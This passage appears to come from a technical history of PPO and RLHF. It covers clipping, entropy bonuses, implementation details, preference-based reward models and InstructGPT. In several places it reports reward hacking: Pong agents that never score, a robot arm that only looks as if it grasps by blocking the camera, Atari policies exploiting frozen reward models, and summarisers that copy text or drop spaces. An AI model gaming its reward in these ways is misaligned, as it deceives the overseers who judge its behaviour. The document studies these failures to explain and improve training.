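The score without a limit is negative because training on one task, half cheetah, made the policy much worse than a random one. Every version with a limit scored at least 0.62, which is strong evidence for having some limit. The evidence for clipping in particular is weaker. Clipping with ε = 0.2 scored highest, but clipping with ε = 0.3 scored slightly below the best penalties, and three seeds per task is a small sample. The adaptive penalty was barely better than a fixed one, although the paper argues that a fixed coefficient is not enough.

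A much larger study later supported clipping. Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020), in *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, trained more than 250,000 agents on five MuJoCo tasks. PPO's objective performed best on four of them and was among the best on the fifth. The plain policy gradient did worse on all five, probably because it is not suited to several passes over the same data. Setting ε to 0.2 or 0.3 worked reasonably well on every task, and the study recommends starting at 0.25.

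### The entropy bonus

The full PPO objective can include two more terms, the value network's loss and an entropy bonus. Long before PPO, Williams and Peng (1991) added entropy maximisation to REINFORCE, an early policy-gradient method, in *Function Optimization using Connectionist Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*. Their version did especially well on tasks with a hierarchical structure.

Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2016), in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, brought the entropy bonus into deep reinforcement learning with A3C, an algorithm that trains one policy on many parallel copies of a task. They found that the bonus improved exploration by keeping the policy from settling too early on a single, inferior action. They set its coefficient to 0.01 for Atari games and a car-racing simulator, and to 0.0001 for MuJoCo tasks.

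PPO's general formula includes an entropy bonus, and the Atari experiments kept its coefficient at 0.01. The robot experiments that established clipping, a comparison on the seven MuJoCo tasks, used no entropy bonus.

The form of a robot's policy helps to explain why it could do without one. For the bell curve, or Gaussian distribution, of a single torque, with centre μ and standard deviation σ, the entropy is the average of minus the logarithm of the density:

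$$H = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln(2\pi\sigma^2) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[(a-\mu)^2]}{2\sigma^2} = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln(2\pi\sigma^2) + \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln(2\pi e\sigma^2)$$

The average squared distance from the centre is σ², so the second term becomes ½ and μ drops out. With natural logarithms, the entropy is 1.42 for σ = 1 and 0.73 for σ = 0.5, and each further halving of σ subtracts 0.69. This entropy can be negative, unlike the entropy of a choice between separate actions. The entropies of independent torques add up.

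In the TRPO paper, the network computed only the means of the Gaussian action distributions. The logarithm of each standard deviation σ was a separate parameter that did not depend on the state, so for a walker with six torques, six numbers determined the policy's entropy in every state. An entropy bonus adds a constant term to the gradient of each of these numbers, pushing it upward.

Researchers can also set the widths directly. For the simulated humanoids in the 2017 paper, Schulman and colleagues lowered the logarithm of σ from −0.7 to −1.6 on a fixed schedule, so the standard deviation fell from about 0.5 to 0.2, and the entropy per torque from 0.72 to −0.18, regardless of what the policy learned. Andrychowicz and colleagues found that performance was very sensitive to the starting width. A value of 0.5 worked best on every task except the hopper, which did better with larger values.

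Later results on the bonus are mixed. *Parseval Regularization for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that PPO omits the bonus by default because it brought no benefit in continuous control. But in the paper's tests on Metaworld, a set of robot-arm tasks, a moderate bonus sometimes helped, while a large one made performance markedly worse.

### Does clipping keep the policy close?

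Clipping stops a sample's own gradient from pushing its ratio further past the bound, but it does not guarantee that the ratio stays within the bound. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, measured the largest ratio in each update while PPO trained a simulated humanoid, and found that it repeatedly exceeded the nominal bound of 1 + ε. The average KL divergence between successive policies nevertheless stayed at levels comparable to the limit of 0.07 that they used for TRPO.

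Both results can be true because the largest ratio comes from a single sample, while the KL divergence is an average. If the centre of one torque's bell curve moves by 0.3 standard deviations, the KL divergence is only 0.045, but an action three standard deviations from the old centre in that direction becomes 2.35 times as likely.

Wang and colleagues studied why ratios leave the interval. A clipped sample contributes no gradient, but steps that improve other samples can push its ratio further out. Momentum, the part of a step that an optimiser carries over from earlier gradients, can do the same. Across their tasks, the conditions for such a push held for 25 to 45 percent of samples. On three tasks, including the walker, more than 30 percent of ratios ended outside the interval, and the largest ratios exceeded 4 on every task.

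They also proved that ratios inside the interval do not guarantee a small KL divergence. Suppose a policy chooses among three actions with probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 percent, and the only sample is of the first action. If the new probabilities are 50, 50 and 0 percent, the ratio for the sampled action is 1, but the KL divergence is infinite because the third action has become impossible. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Policy Optimization*, object that this is an extreme case with a single sample. Over a large batch, the total variation distance, another measure of the difference between two policies, equals half the average distance of the ratios from 1. Keeping the ratios close to 1 would therefore limit it, but clipping often fails to keep them there.

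Both papers propose objectives that pull a policy back once it has moved too far. With the version by Wang and colleagues, the walker reached a set score in about 60 percent as many time steps as with PPO, and its final reward was about 15 percent higher.

### Code-level details

Engstrom and colleagues also examined how much of PPO's success came from clipping. OpenAI's Baselines code included nine implementation details that the 2017 paper mentioned only briefly or not at all. For example, the code rescaled rewards, normalised the robot's observations, used special starting weights, lowered the learning rate during training, and clipped the value network's predictions as well as the policy's ratios.

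None of these details requires PPO, so the researchers could remove them from PPO to make PPO-M and add them to TRPO to make TRPO+. For a fifth version, they removed clipping from PPO but kept whichever details worked best. They trained at least 80 agents for each average reward in the table.

| Algorithm | Walker | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO-M (without the details) | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
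| TRPO | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| TRPO+ (with the details) | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| PPO without clipping | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |

Adding or removing the implementation details changed the reward by up to 557 on the walker, about 420 on the hopper and 444 on the humanoid. Switching between PPO and TRPO while keeping the details the same changed it by at most 242, 99 and 224. On the humanoid, TRPO with the details clearly beat PPO. The details also affected how far the policy moved in each update, measured by KL divergence, which kept rising during training without them but peaked halfway through and then fell with them.

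PPO without clipping did about as well as ordinary PPO on the humanoid and somewhat worse on the other two tasks. This seems to contradict both the 2017 test, in which removing the limit was disastrous, and the results of Wang and colleagues, who found that training failed on all their tasks when they removed clipping or raised ε to 0.6. The learning rates probably explain much of the difference. Engstrom and colleagues searched for the best settings for each algorithm, and the policy's learning rate came out five to eight times lower without clipping than with it. Clipping makes larger steps safer, but small steps can also keep a policy near its predecessor.

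A programmer who implemented only the formula in the 2017 PPO paper would have had something close to PPO-M, which scored 15 to 17 percent below the full version. Copying the code avoided this loss, but the code also included choices that suited robots or that nobody had tested separately. Andrychowicz and colleagues found that clipping the value network's predictions made performance worse at every threshold they tried. Normalising observations was crucial on four of their five tasks, but it makes sense for joint angles and speeds, not for text. Even with ε kept at 0.2, a new model's policy could move a different distance in each update, because that distance also depends on the learning rate, the optimiser and the number of passes over each batch.

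## 2017 to 2018: Human preferences replace the reward on MuJoCo and Atari

In all the experiments described so far, a programmer wrote a formula for the reward. This is easy for walking forward but hard for many other tasks, such as cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, two examples from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). A formula based on the robot's sensors might roughly describe the goal, but a policy could score well without doing what its designers wanted. Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind replaced the formula with a reward model, a neural network that learns from human judgements.

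People can often judge a behaviour that they could not demonstrate, such as a backflip by a one-legged robot. But deep reinforcement learning takes hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and a person supplying the rewards directly would have to watch all of it. The reward model instead learns from a small sample of human judgements and scores the rest of the experience.

### Acting, comparing and fitting

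Three processes run at the same time. In the first, the policy acts in the simulator, the reward model gives each step a reward, and an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm updates the policy to increase the total reward. In the second, the software picks pairs of clips from the recorded behaviour, and a person chooses the better clip of each pair. In the third, the reward model trains on the comparisons collected so far, and the first process receives its new parameters. The reward for the same movement can therefore change while the policy is learning.

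The clips lasted one to two seconds. The person could also answer "tie" or "can't tell", and the software discarded pairs marked "can't tell". Most of the judges were contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. For the walker, their instructions were to prefer the clip in which the joint between the three limbs moved further to the right, and to use the joint's height as a tiebreaker. Answers took three to five seconds on average.

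Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare clips rather than score them because people's comparisons were more consistent. They chose the clip length based on how long people took to answer. With very short clips, people needed a while to understand the situation, and with longer ones, the response time grew roughly in proportion to the clip length. The team used about the shortest clips for which this was true.

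They also removed clues about the goal from the simulator. In the standard walker task, an episode ends when the robot falls, from which the learner can infer that falling is bad. The modified task continued after a fall, with a penalty that the policy could learn about only through the comparisons. In the Atari games, a black rectangle covered the score.

### The preference formula

To learn from comparisons, the reward model has to predict them. The formula adds up the predicted rewards r̂ over each clip and turns the two sums into a probability:

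$$\hat{P}[1 \succ 2] = \frac{e^{\sum \hat{r}(\text{clip 1})}}{e^{\sum \hat{r}(\text{clip 1})} + e^{\sum \hat{r}(\text{clip 2})}}$$

Here 1 ≻ 2 means that the person prefers clip 1. This is the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952 for estimating scores from paired comparisons. Elo ratings in chess work similarly, since the difference between two players' ratings gives the probability that one beats the other.

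If the predicted rewards add up to 2 for clip 1 and 1 for clip 2, the predicted probability that the person prefers clip 1 is e² ÷ (e² + e¹) = 7.39 ÷ 10.11 = 0.73. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the person's choice. The loss is 0.31 if the person chooses clip 1 and 1.31 if they choose clip 2. A tie counts as half a choice for each clip.

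People also make careless mistakes, and they make them even when one clip is clearly better. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10 percent chance that the person answers at random. Half of those random answers favour each clip, so the prediction becomes 0.9 × P̂ + 0.05. In the example, it falls from 0.73 to 0.71. The allowance matters much more when the sums are far apart:

| Summed rewards | Prediction for clip 1 | With the allowance | Loss if the person picks clip 2 | With the allowance |
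|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 1.31 | 1.23 |
| 5 and 1 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 4.02 | 2.72 |
| 11 and 1 | 0.99995 | 0.95 | 10.00 | 3.00 |

The allowance for labeling errors caps the loss on any one comparison at 3.00. Without it, a single label entered by mistake could outweigh many correct predictions.

The person judges a whole clip, but the reward model produces a reward for every step. On the robot tasks, a clip contained 15 to 60 steps. If the person prefers clip 1 in the example, the gradient of the loss (ignoring the allowance) pushes up the reward of every step in clip 1 with a strength of 1 − 0.73 = 0.27 and pushes down the reward of every step in clip 2 equally. One comparison therefore doesn't show which steps within a clip were good or bad. The model can learn the difference only because similar movements recur in many clips, some preferred and some not.

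The formula also doesn't determine the level of the rewards. For two clips of equal length, adding 5 to every step's reward raises both sums by the same amount, so it doesn't change the prediction. The team therefore shifted the rewards to a mean of zero and rescaled them to a fixed standard deviation, 1 for the robots and 0.05 for Atari. With the small Atari value, they could keep the learning rate and entropy bonus that already worked with the real game rewards.

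### Three reward models and the choice of clips

A few hundred comparisons are not much data for a neural network. The team trained an ensemble of three reward models, each on its own random resample of the comparisons. They normalised each model's output and used the average as the reward. For each model, they held back about 37 percent of the data to check for overfitting. They adjusted the regularisation, a penalty on large weights, to keep the loss on the held-out data between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss.

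The software also used the ensemble to choose which pairs to show the person. It drew ten times as many pairs as it needed, had all three models predict the preference for each, and sent the person the pairs on which the predictions varied most. If the models gave 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 for one pair and 0.7 each for another, it would choose the first pair, because the person's answer would show that at least one model was badly wrong.

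Disagreement is a crude measure of how useful an answer will be. In tests with simulated answers, choosing pairs by disagreement gave worse results on some tasks than choosing them at random.

### A larger entropy bonus for a changing reward

Any reinforcement-learning algorithm can use the reward model's output for each step. Christiano and colleagues preferred policy-gradient methods because these had worked well with changing rewards in earlier research. They used TRPO for the robots, with γ = 0.995 and λ = 0.97, both within the ranges that had worked best for two-legged walking in 2015. They used A2C for Atari, with γ = 0.99 and the usual entropy bonus of 0.01. A2C is a version of A3C in which the parallel copies update the policy together.

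*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* kept the settings that worked for ordinary rewards, except for TRPO's entropy bonus. The bonus's coefficient was 0.01 on every robot task except the swimmer, where it was 0.001. The paper's reason for the change was that TRPO relies on the trust region to keep the policy exploring. The trust region stops the policy from narrowing its choice of torques too quickly, but the policy can still become very narrow over many updates. This does little harm under a fixed reward if the policy has found a good gait. But when the reward is learned, new comparisons may show that the gait is not what people wanted, and a narrow policy will rarely produce the movements that the corrected reward favours.

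For comparison, Mnih and colleagues had used a coefficient of 0.0001 for MuJoCo in 2016. The two numbers are not on the same scale, since the weight of an entropy bonus depends on the size of the rewards, but the direction of the change is clear. The evidence that the change helped is weaker, because the team did not include the entropy bonus among the parts of the method it removed one at a time to test them.

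### Results on robots and games

On eight simulated robot tasks, training with 700 human comparisons came close to matching training with the real reward, although learning was less stable. Simulated answers, which always favoured the clip with the higher real reward, worked slightly better than human ones in most cases. With 1,400 simulated answers, the policies did slightly better on average than policies trained on the real reward. The learned reward may have been easier to learn from because it gave credit to behaviour that usually comes before a high reward. The human results are less certain than the simulated ones because each comes from a single run, and one of the researchers gave the answers for two of the tasks.

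The results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons each, were mixed. With simulated answers, BeamRider and Pong policies matched or came close to ordinary training after only 3,300 comparisons, while Space Invaders and Breakout policies improved but never matched it. Human answers usually worked as well as simulated ones or slightly worse. On Q*bert, the policy trained on human answers never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. On Enduro, a driving game, the policy trained on human answers beat the one that A3C trained on the game's score. A policy that acts at random rarely overtakes a car, so the score provided little signal for ordinary training, but people also rewarded progress towards overtaking.

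The researchers also taught behaviours for which no reward existed. The Hopper, a one-legged robot, learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons that took a person less than an hour. The policy practised for about 70 hours of simulated time, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). The person saw about 1 percent of this, since 900 pairs of 1.5-second clips amount to 45 minutes of video. For comparison, the researchers spent two hours writing a reward formula by hand, which multiplied the speed of backward rotation by a factor that grew with height. The formula also produced a backflip, but a much less elegant one.

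Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 human comparisons for Atari cost $36 at the US minimum wage and that the computing for one run cost about $25, so human judgement was no longer the obvious bottleneck.

### When the comparisons stop early

The most important test varied when the comparisons were collected. In one condition, the researchers collected all of them at the start of training, when the policy was still acting more or less at random. The resulting reward models captured only part of the real reward, and policies that maximised them sometimes behaved bizarrely. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies.

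A random Pong player loses many points and scores few, so early clips probably contained plenty of evidence that missing the ball is bad and little that scoring is good. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) describes how the policy then reaches situations on which nobody has given feedback. If the reward model overestimates the reward in those situations, the policy learns to seek them out, which is called reward hacking. Limiting the size of each policy update does not prevent this, because many small updates can still move the policy far from the behaviour that people judged. Comparisons collected throughout training can correct the reward model as the policy changes.

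Human comparisons cannot correct a mistake that the person comparing also makes. According to OpenAI, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. More comparisons of the same kind would have rewarded the trick again. The researchers solved the problem by drawing thick white lines in the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

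Other tests supported the use of clips and comparisons, at least for robots. When people compared single frames instead of clips, it took considerably more comparisons to reach the same result. Training the reward model to predict a clip's actual total reward worked much worse on robot tasks than training it to predict comparisons, probably because those totals varied so widely in size. On Atari, where the researchers had reduced every reward to little more than its sign, neither training method was consistently better.

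### Demonstrations and a frozen reward model

Comparisons can only favour behaviour that the policy already shows occasionally. In Montezuma's Revenge, where a player must make a long series of moves before earning any points, a random policy gives a judge almost no basis for preferring one attempt over another. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) therefore added recordings of an expert playing three to nine episodes of each game. The policy first learned to imitate the expert, then trained on a learned reward, using up to 6,800 comparisons per game.

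Combining demonstrations with comparisons beat pure imitation in seven of nine games and surpassed human play in Pong and Enduro. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, comparisons without demonstrations produced no progress. Most of these experiments used simulated answers to the comparisons instead of human ones.

Ibarz and colleagues also replaced the policy gradient with deep Q-learning, which learns the value of each action and usually takes the one with the highest value. Without demonstrations, their agents scored higher than the 2017 agents on some games and lower on others. The score on Enduro rose from 0 to about 1,600, for example, while the score on BeamRider fell from 10,000 to 3,000. Learning from preferences therefore didn't depend on policy gradients.

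Their clearest evidence of reward hacking came from freezing the reward models from their most successful runs and training new policies on them from scratch. The frozen models did not help learning significantly in any game, although a finished reward model ought to make learning easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the predicted reward kept rising while the real score collapsed. When people or the simulated judge continued to compare clips during training, the score sometimes dropped for a while, but lasting reward hacking appeared only with frozen models. The frozen-model result is stronger evidence than the Pong example from 2017, because these reward models had already been trained on the behaviour of a good policy and still had loopholes.

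Real people introduced problems that the simulated judge did not. They made mistakes in 5 to 10 percent of comparisons. The 10 percent allowance for random answers assumes an error rate of about 5 percent on clear-cut pairs, since half of random answers are right by luck, so it was about right or somewhat low. People also tried to teach strategy. In Montezuma's Revenge, the human judge penalised deaths, which the game's score does not, and the policy became passive. In Pong and Breakout, the human judge cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the policy could sometimes get more reward by dropping the ball and getting an easy hit after the restart.

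### From clips to complete responses

OpenAI published code for the 2017 method, and its *Gathering human feedback* reports that it worked with PPO and two other algorithms. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the method to text in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They kept human comparisons, normalised rewards and a policy-gradient algorithm (PPO), and adapted the preference formula to four options.

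*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) criticises the preference formula's use of summed rewards and proposes that people judge a clip by its regret, meaning how far its actions fell short of the best ones available. Suppose one walker moves quickly but is about to fall, while another recovers from a stumble and gains little ground. Summed rewards favour the first, but a person might well prefer the second. The contractors in 2017 had instructions to judge only what happened in the clip, which makes the summed formula more plausible for that experiment. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports that regret fits a set of human preferences better, but that summed rewards are still attractive because they are simpler to learn.

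Much of this dispute does not apply to language models. The 2022 paper shows that the two formulas agree if both segments begin in the same state, run to the end of the episode and have predictable transitions. Two complete responses to one prompt meet all three conditions.

The method lost its per-step reward when it moved to complete responses. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained their reward model to give an entire summary one score, so the formula compared two single scores instead of two sums of per-step rewards. The reward model for robots had spread each judgement over dozens of steps, which the value network and GAE did instead in language-model training.

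Ibarz and colleagues had already dropped the ensemble in 2018 because choosing clips by disagreement was no better than choosing them at random and slowed down training. There was more reason to keep collecting comparisons continuously, given what had happened in Pong, but this was difficult to organise. Stiennon and colleagues instead sent large batches of comparisons to their judges and retrained the models between batches, which made it easier to check the quality of the answers. They kept the reward model frozen while a policy trained, as in the experiments that had produced the worst reward hacking on Atari.

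Both features have since returned in some research. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) updated a reward model after every 64 comparisons while training a nine-billion-parameter language model. The language model generated 16 responses to each prompt, and an ensemble of 100 small networks attached to the reward model selected the pair whose comparison had the most uncertain outcome. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, this method performed as well as one that used 200,000 comparisons collected before training. A larger reward model simulated all the human choices by sampling from the preference formula, so the experiment leaves out the careless mistakes and misguided coaching that Ibarz and colleagues found in real people.

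## 2019 to 2022: PPO is fitted to language models

In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues applied PPO to text using PPO2, the existing version in OpenAI's Baselines code. They used it to train GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters that chooses each token from a vocabulary of 50,257. Their paper lists a few changed settings and reports "default values for the other parameters". OpenAI had tested PPO on continuous control and Atari games, so nobody had chosen these defaults for text. The table compares the defaults in *ppo2.py* with the settings for GPT-2.

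| Setting | PPO2 default | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor γ | 0.99 | 1 |
| GAE weight λ | 0.95 | Default |
| Clipping ε | 0.2 | Default |
| Entropy bonus | 0 | Default |
| Weight of the value loss | 0.5 | Default |
| Limit on the gradient's size | 0.5 | Default |
| Passes over each batch | 4 | 4 |
| Gradient steps per pass | 4 | 1 |
| Learning rate | 0.0003 | 0.000014 (style), 0.000007 (summaries) |

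The learning rate changed most, falling to between a twentieth and a fortieth of the default. Each gradient step also used far more data. In the 2017 robot experiments, PPO took 320 gradient steps for every 2,048 time steps. On GPT-2's style tasks, it took four for every 24,576 tokens (1,024 responses of 24 tokens each). The clipping interval was still 0.8 to 1.2, but the policy had much less opportunity to leave it. The entropy bonus stayed at zero, and a penalty for drifting away from the reference model served a similar purpose.

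### Happy endings and copied sentences

In the style tasks, the model received an excerpt of 32 to 64 tokens from a book and continued it. Labelers saw four continuations and chose the most positive one or, in a second task, the most vividly descriptive one. After training on 5,000 such choices, the model produced text that beat its text from before reinforcement learning in 88 percent of comparisons for positivity and 86 percent for descriptiveness. Using 20,000 choices did not clearly improve the results. Training on human choices also worked better than training on a classifier of Amazon reviews, with labelers preferring the resulting text 77 percent of the time.

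Ziegler and colleagues used 60,000 comparisons per dataset to train GPT-2 to summarise news articles and Reddit posts in up to 75 tokens. The trained models mostly copied, lifting whole sentences from the source 71 percent of the time for Reddit posts and 98 percent for news. Labelers still preferred these summaries to human-written ones in 96 percent of comparisons for Reddit and 84 percent for news. But they preferred the first three sentences of the source to the models' summaries, by 55 to 45 for Reddit and 60 to 40 for news.

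Copying text from the source makes it easy for a summary to be accurate. The researchers checked 30 of the PPO-trained model's summaries from each dataset and found 26 and 29 accurate, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained to imitate human summaries. Under the instructions, labelers penalised inaccuracy but not copying, and a labeler in a hurry can check a copied sentence quickly. The researchers agreed with one another on about 60 percent of four-way choices but with the labelers on only about 40 percent. The problem therefore lay in what the labelers rewarded rather than in PPO.

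In a more drastic case, a programming error reversed the sign of the reward. This would normally produce gibberish, but the penalty for drifting from the reference model kept the text fluent. Labelers had instructions to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model learned to write nothing else, whatever the prompt. The researchers were asleep during training and noticed only when it had finished.

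### A separate value network

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues returned to the Reddit posts with larger models, of 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters. They first trained each model on human-written summaries, then used PPO with γ = 1, λ = 0.95 and four passes over each batch. They also trained and monitored the labelers much more closely, who now agreed with researchers on 77 percent of two-way comparisons.

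Their main change to PPO was to the value network. In 2019, it had shared all its layers with the policy and added only one output. According to Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), a reproduction of the 2019 code, this output's weights all started at zero. Its early errors were therefore large, and correcting them also changed the layers that the policy used to generate text. This does little harm to a robot's policy, which starts with random parameters, but it can make a language model lose some of what it learned in pretraining.

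Stiennon and colleagues gave the value network its own parameters, initialized from the reward model. In a direct comparison, separate policy and value networks achieved clearly higher rewards than a shared network. Separating them required more memory, since training now involved four large networks: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value network.

Labelers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter PPO model's summaries to the human-written ones 61 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for a model ten times larger that had only imitated human summaries. The PPO models wrote longer summaries, which explains some of the advantage, but correcting for length lowered their scores by only about 5 percentage points. Copying was no longer a particular problem. About 46 percent of the word pairs in the larger PPO model's summaries also appeared in the post in the same order,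 compared with 49 percent for the imitation model of the same size.

The reward model still had limits. As the researchers let policies drift further from the starting model, labelers' ratings first improved and then fell. Eventually, the summaries with the highest predicted rewards were the ones people liked least.

### InstructGPT

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues extended the method from summaries to almost any request. They trained GPT-3 models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters and called the results InstructGPT. The prompts came mainly from users of OpenAI's models. About 40 contractors wrote example responses and ranked four to nine model responses to each prompt.

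A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairwise comparisons. When the researchers shuffled all comparisons together, the reward model was trained on each response up to eight times in a single pass and overfitted. They solved this by processing all comparisons for a prompt together. They used one 6-billion-parameter reward model for policies of every size and initialized a value network of the same size from it. A 175-billion-parameter reward model would have needed much more computing power, and its training was too unstable for it to initialize the value network well.

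PPO kept ε at 0.2 and used no discounting, but it went through each batch only once. It split each batch of 512 responses across eight gradient steps.

The new element was pretraining data. After PPO, the models did worse than GPT-3 on several standard tests, so the researchers added a second gradient to every step to make ordinary pretraining text more probable. They multiplied this gradient by 27.8 and used eight times as many pretraining examples as responses. The table gives the 175-billion-parameter models' scores, out of 100, on two reading comprehension tests, SQuAD and DROP, and on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the most sensible continuation of a text. The prompts contained no worked examples.

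| Test | GPT-3 | Example responses only | PPO | PPO with pretraining data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| HellaSwag | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| DROP | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |

The additional gradient recovered most of the loss on SQuAD and more than all of it on HellaSwag, but hardly any on DROP, where training on example responses had already caused most of the loss before PPO began. On the smallest model, Ouyang and colleagues tried strengthening the penalty for drifting from the reference model instead, but even 100 times its usual strength did not recover the losses.

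Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85 percent of the time, and they preferred even the 1.3-billion-parameter version to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Some of the improvement came from training on example responses, so a fairer test of reinforcement learning is to compare InstructGPT with a 175-billion-parameter model trained only on those examples. Labelers preferred InstructGPT in that comparison 73 percent of the time.

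### One training step on a five-token response

In an invented example, a Reddit post describes how its writer lost their keys last week. The policy samples one token at a time and produces "Lost my keys yesterday", followed by the end-of-text token. The software records the probability of each token because the current model will be the old policy in the next update.

The reward model then takes the post and the complete summary and outputs a score of 0.80. Each token's reward is a small penalty or bonus that depends on how far the policy has drifted from the reference model, and the score is added to the reward for the last token, end-of-text. That token has a drift bonus of 0.01, so its reward is 0.81.

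Next, for each token, the value network predicts the remaining reward from the preceding text. The errors δ and the advantages follow from these predictions as in the earlier four-step example, with γ = 1 and λ = 0.95.

| Token | Reward | Predicted value before it | δ | Advantage | Normalised advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost | −0.02 | 0.50 | +0.08 | +0.22 | +0.43 |
| my | 0 | 0.60 | 0 | +0.15 | +0.24 |
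| keys | −0.05 | 0.60 | +0.75 | +0.16 | +0.26 |
| yesterday | −0.03 | 1.40 | −0.73 | −0.63 | −1.69 |
| (end of text) | +0.81 | 0.70 | +0.11 | +0.11 | +0.15 |

The prediction rises to 1.40 after "keys", the main point of the post, and falls to 0.70 after the incorrect word "yesterday". The advantage of "yesterday" is therefore strongly negative. The advantage of "keys" is only +0.16, despite its error of +0.75, because with λ = 0.95 it also includes nearly all of the negative error that followed. Other responses in the batch may continue correctly after "keys", and the word gets full credit only in the average over many of them.

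The last column shows the advantages normalised as in PPO2, assuming a batch mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.40. Normalising keeps updates similar in size whether the scores in a batch are close together or far apart.

Finally, the policy and the value network take their gradient steps. Every probability ratio starts at 1. Suppose that after three passes the probability of "yesterday" has fallen from 0.30 to 0.23. Its ratio is then 0.77, below the limit of 0.8, so the fourth pass applies no further downward push from this token. If the probability of "keys" has risen from 0.50 to 0.54, its ratio is 1.08 and the token still contributes to the policy's update. The value network's target for the text up to "keys" is its old prediction plus the unnormalised advantage, 1.40 − 0.63 = 0.77, so training lowers its prediction. The software then discards the batch and samples new responses.

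### Details that text required

This description leaves out details that can make training fail. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, rebuilt the 2020 summarisation experiment with openly available models and documented more than 20 such details.

Dropout, a common technique that switches off random parts of a network during training, makes the same model give the same token a different probability each time. If "yesterday" has a probability of 0.30 during sampling and 0.23 when the update begins, the ratio between them is already 0.77 before any update has changed the policy, and PPO would clip it. Huang and colleagues therefore turned dropout off, as Ziegler and colleagues had done. The ratio can also signal a problem in training. The *TRL documentation*, for Hugging Face's widely used training library, advises users to check that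 it stays around 1.0 and to investigate if it reaches 2.0 or 0.1.

Sampling temperature can cause a similar mismatch. A temperature below 1 makes likely tokens more likely, so the code has to apply the same temperature when it recomputes probabilities. In an informal test without this correction, Hugging Face found that the policy drifted from the reference model faster than expected and performed worse.

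PPO also has to use the reward model's score at the end-of-text token, because the reward model outputs a score after every token but its training loss uses only that one. Huang and colleagues found that the other scores were almost always negative for every reward model and policy they examined. In one summary, the score was −4.87 after the first token and 0.65 at the end.

The outputs for unfinished text are probably negative because of how the scale is set. After training, the researchers shift all outputs by one constant so that human-written summaries average zero, which makes zero the score for a complete summary of human quality. The network was never trained to score unfinished text, so it presumably applies what it learned from complete summaries, and by that standard a fragment such as "Lost my" is very poor. These outputs are by-products, not scores for individual words. A program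 that reads the score one position too early would give the policy a large, unwarranted penalty.

A response with no end-of-text token has no valid score, so Huang and colleagues gave it a fixed score of −1. This also taught the policy to finish within the length limit. The rule goes back to 2019, when Ziegler and colleagues gave −1 to any story continuation without a full stop between tokens 16 and 24. Their code always sampled the full 24 tokens, even after an end-of-text token.

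When the value network is initialised from the reward model, it starts with the same negative outputs. It therefore predicts low values for nearly all unfinished text at first, and has to learn to forecast the final score during PPO. Normalising the advantages removes some of this initial error by subtracting the batch mean.

Robot states always contain the same number of values, but prompts and responses vary in length. To process them together, the software adds padding tokens to the shorter ones, and the model must ignore these tokens. Many programmers use the end-of-text token for padding. Huang and colleagues advise against this, because the software then ignores the real end-of-text tokens too when the model trains on example summaries, so the model never learns to stop. They also put the padding to the left of each prompt, so that every response begins directly after its prompt.

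With these details in place, the largest model (6.9 billion parameters) wrote summaries that GPT-3.5 preferred to human-written ones nearly 80 percent of the time. In two runs, a 1-billion-parameter model learned to leave out the spaces between words. These runs reached higher rewards than the others of that size, but GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries less than 20 percent of the time.

### Why the robot defaults still worked

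Responses were at first short enough that the final score directly affected every token's advantage, even if the value network was inaccurate. With γ = 1 and λ = 0.95, the error at the last token of a 24-token continuation has a weight of 0.95²³, or 31 percent, in the first token's advantage. For a 48-token summary, the longest that Stiennon and colleagues allowed, the weight is 9 percent. InstructGPT's responses could be up to 1,000 tokens long, and in responses of that length the advantages of early tokens depend almost entirely on the value network.

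The policy also started out competent. GPT-2 could already write plausible sentences, some more positive in tone than others. Training only had to make the more positive ones more frequent, which small updates can do without an entropy bonus. Huang and colleagues compared a finished model with its pretrained version. Most tokens in the finished model's summaries were still the pretrained model's most likely token, and the differences were concentrated at the beginning and end of the summaries.

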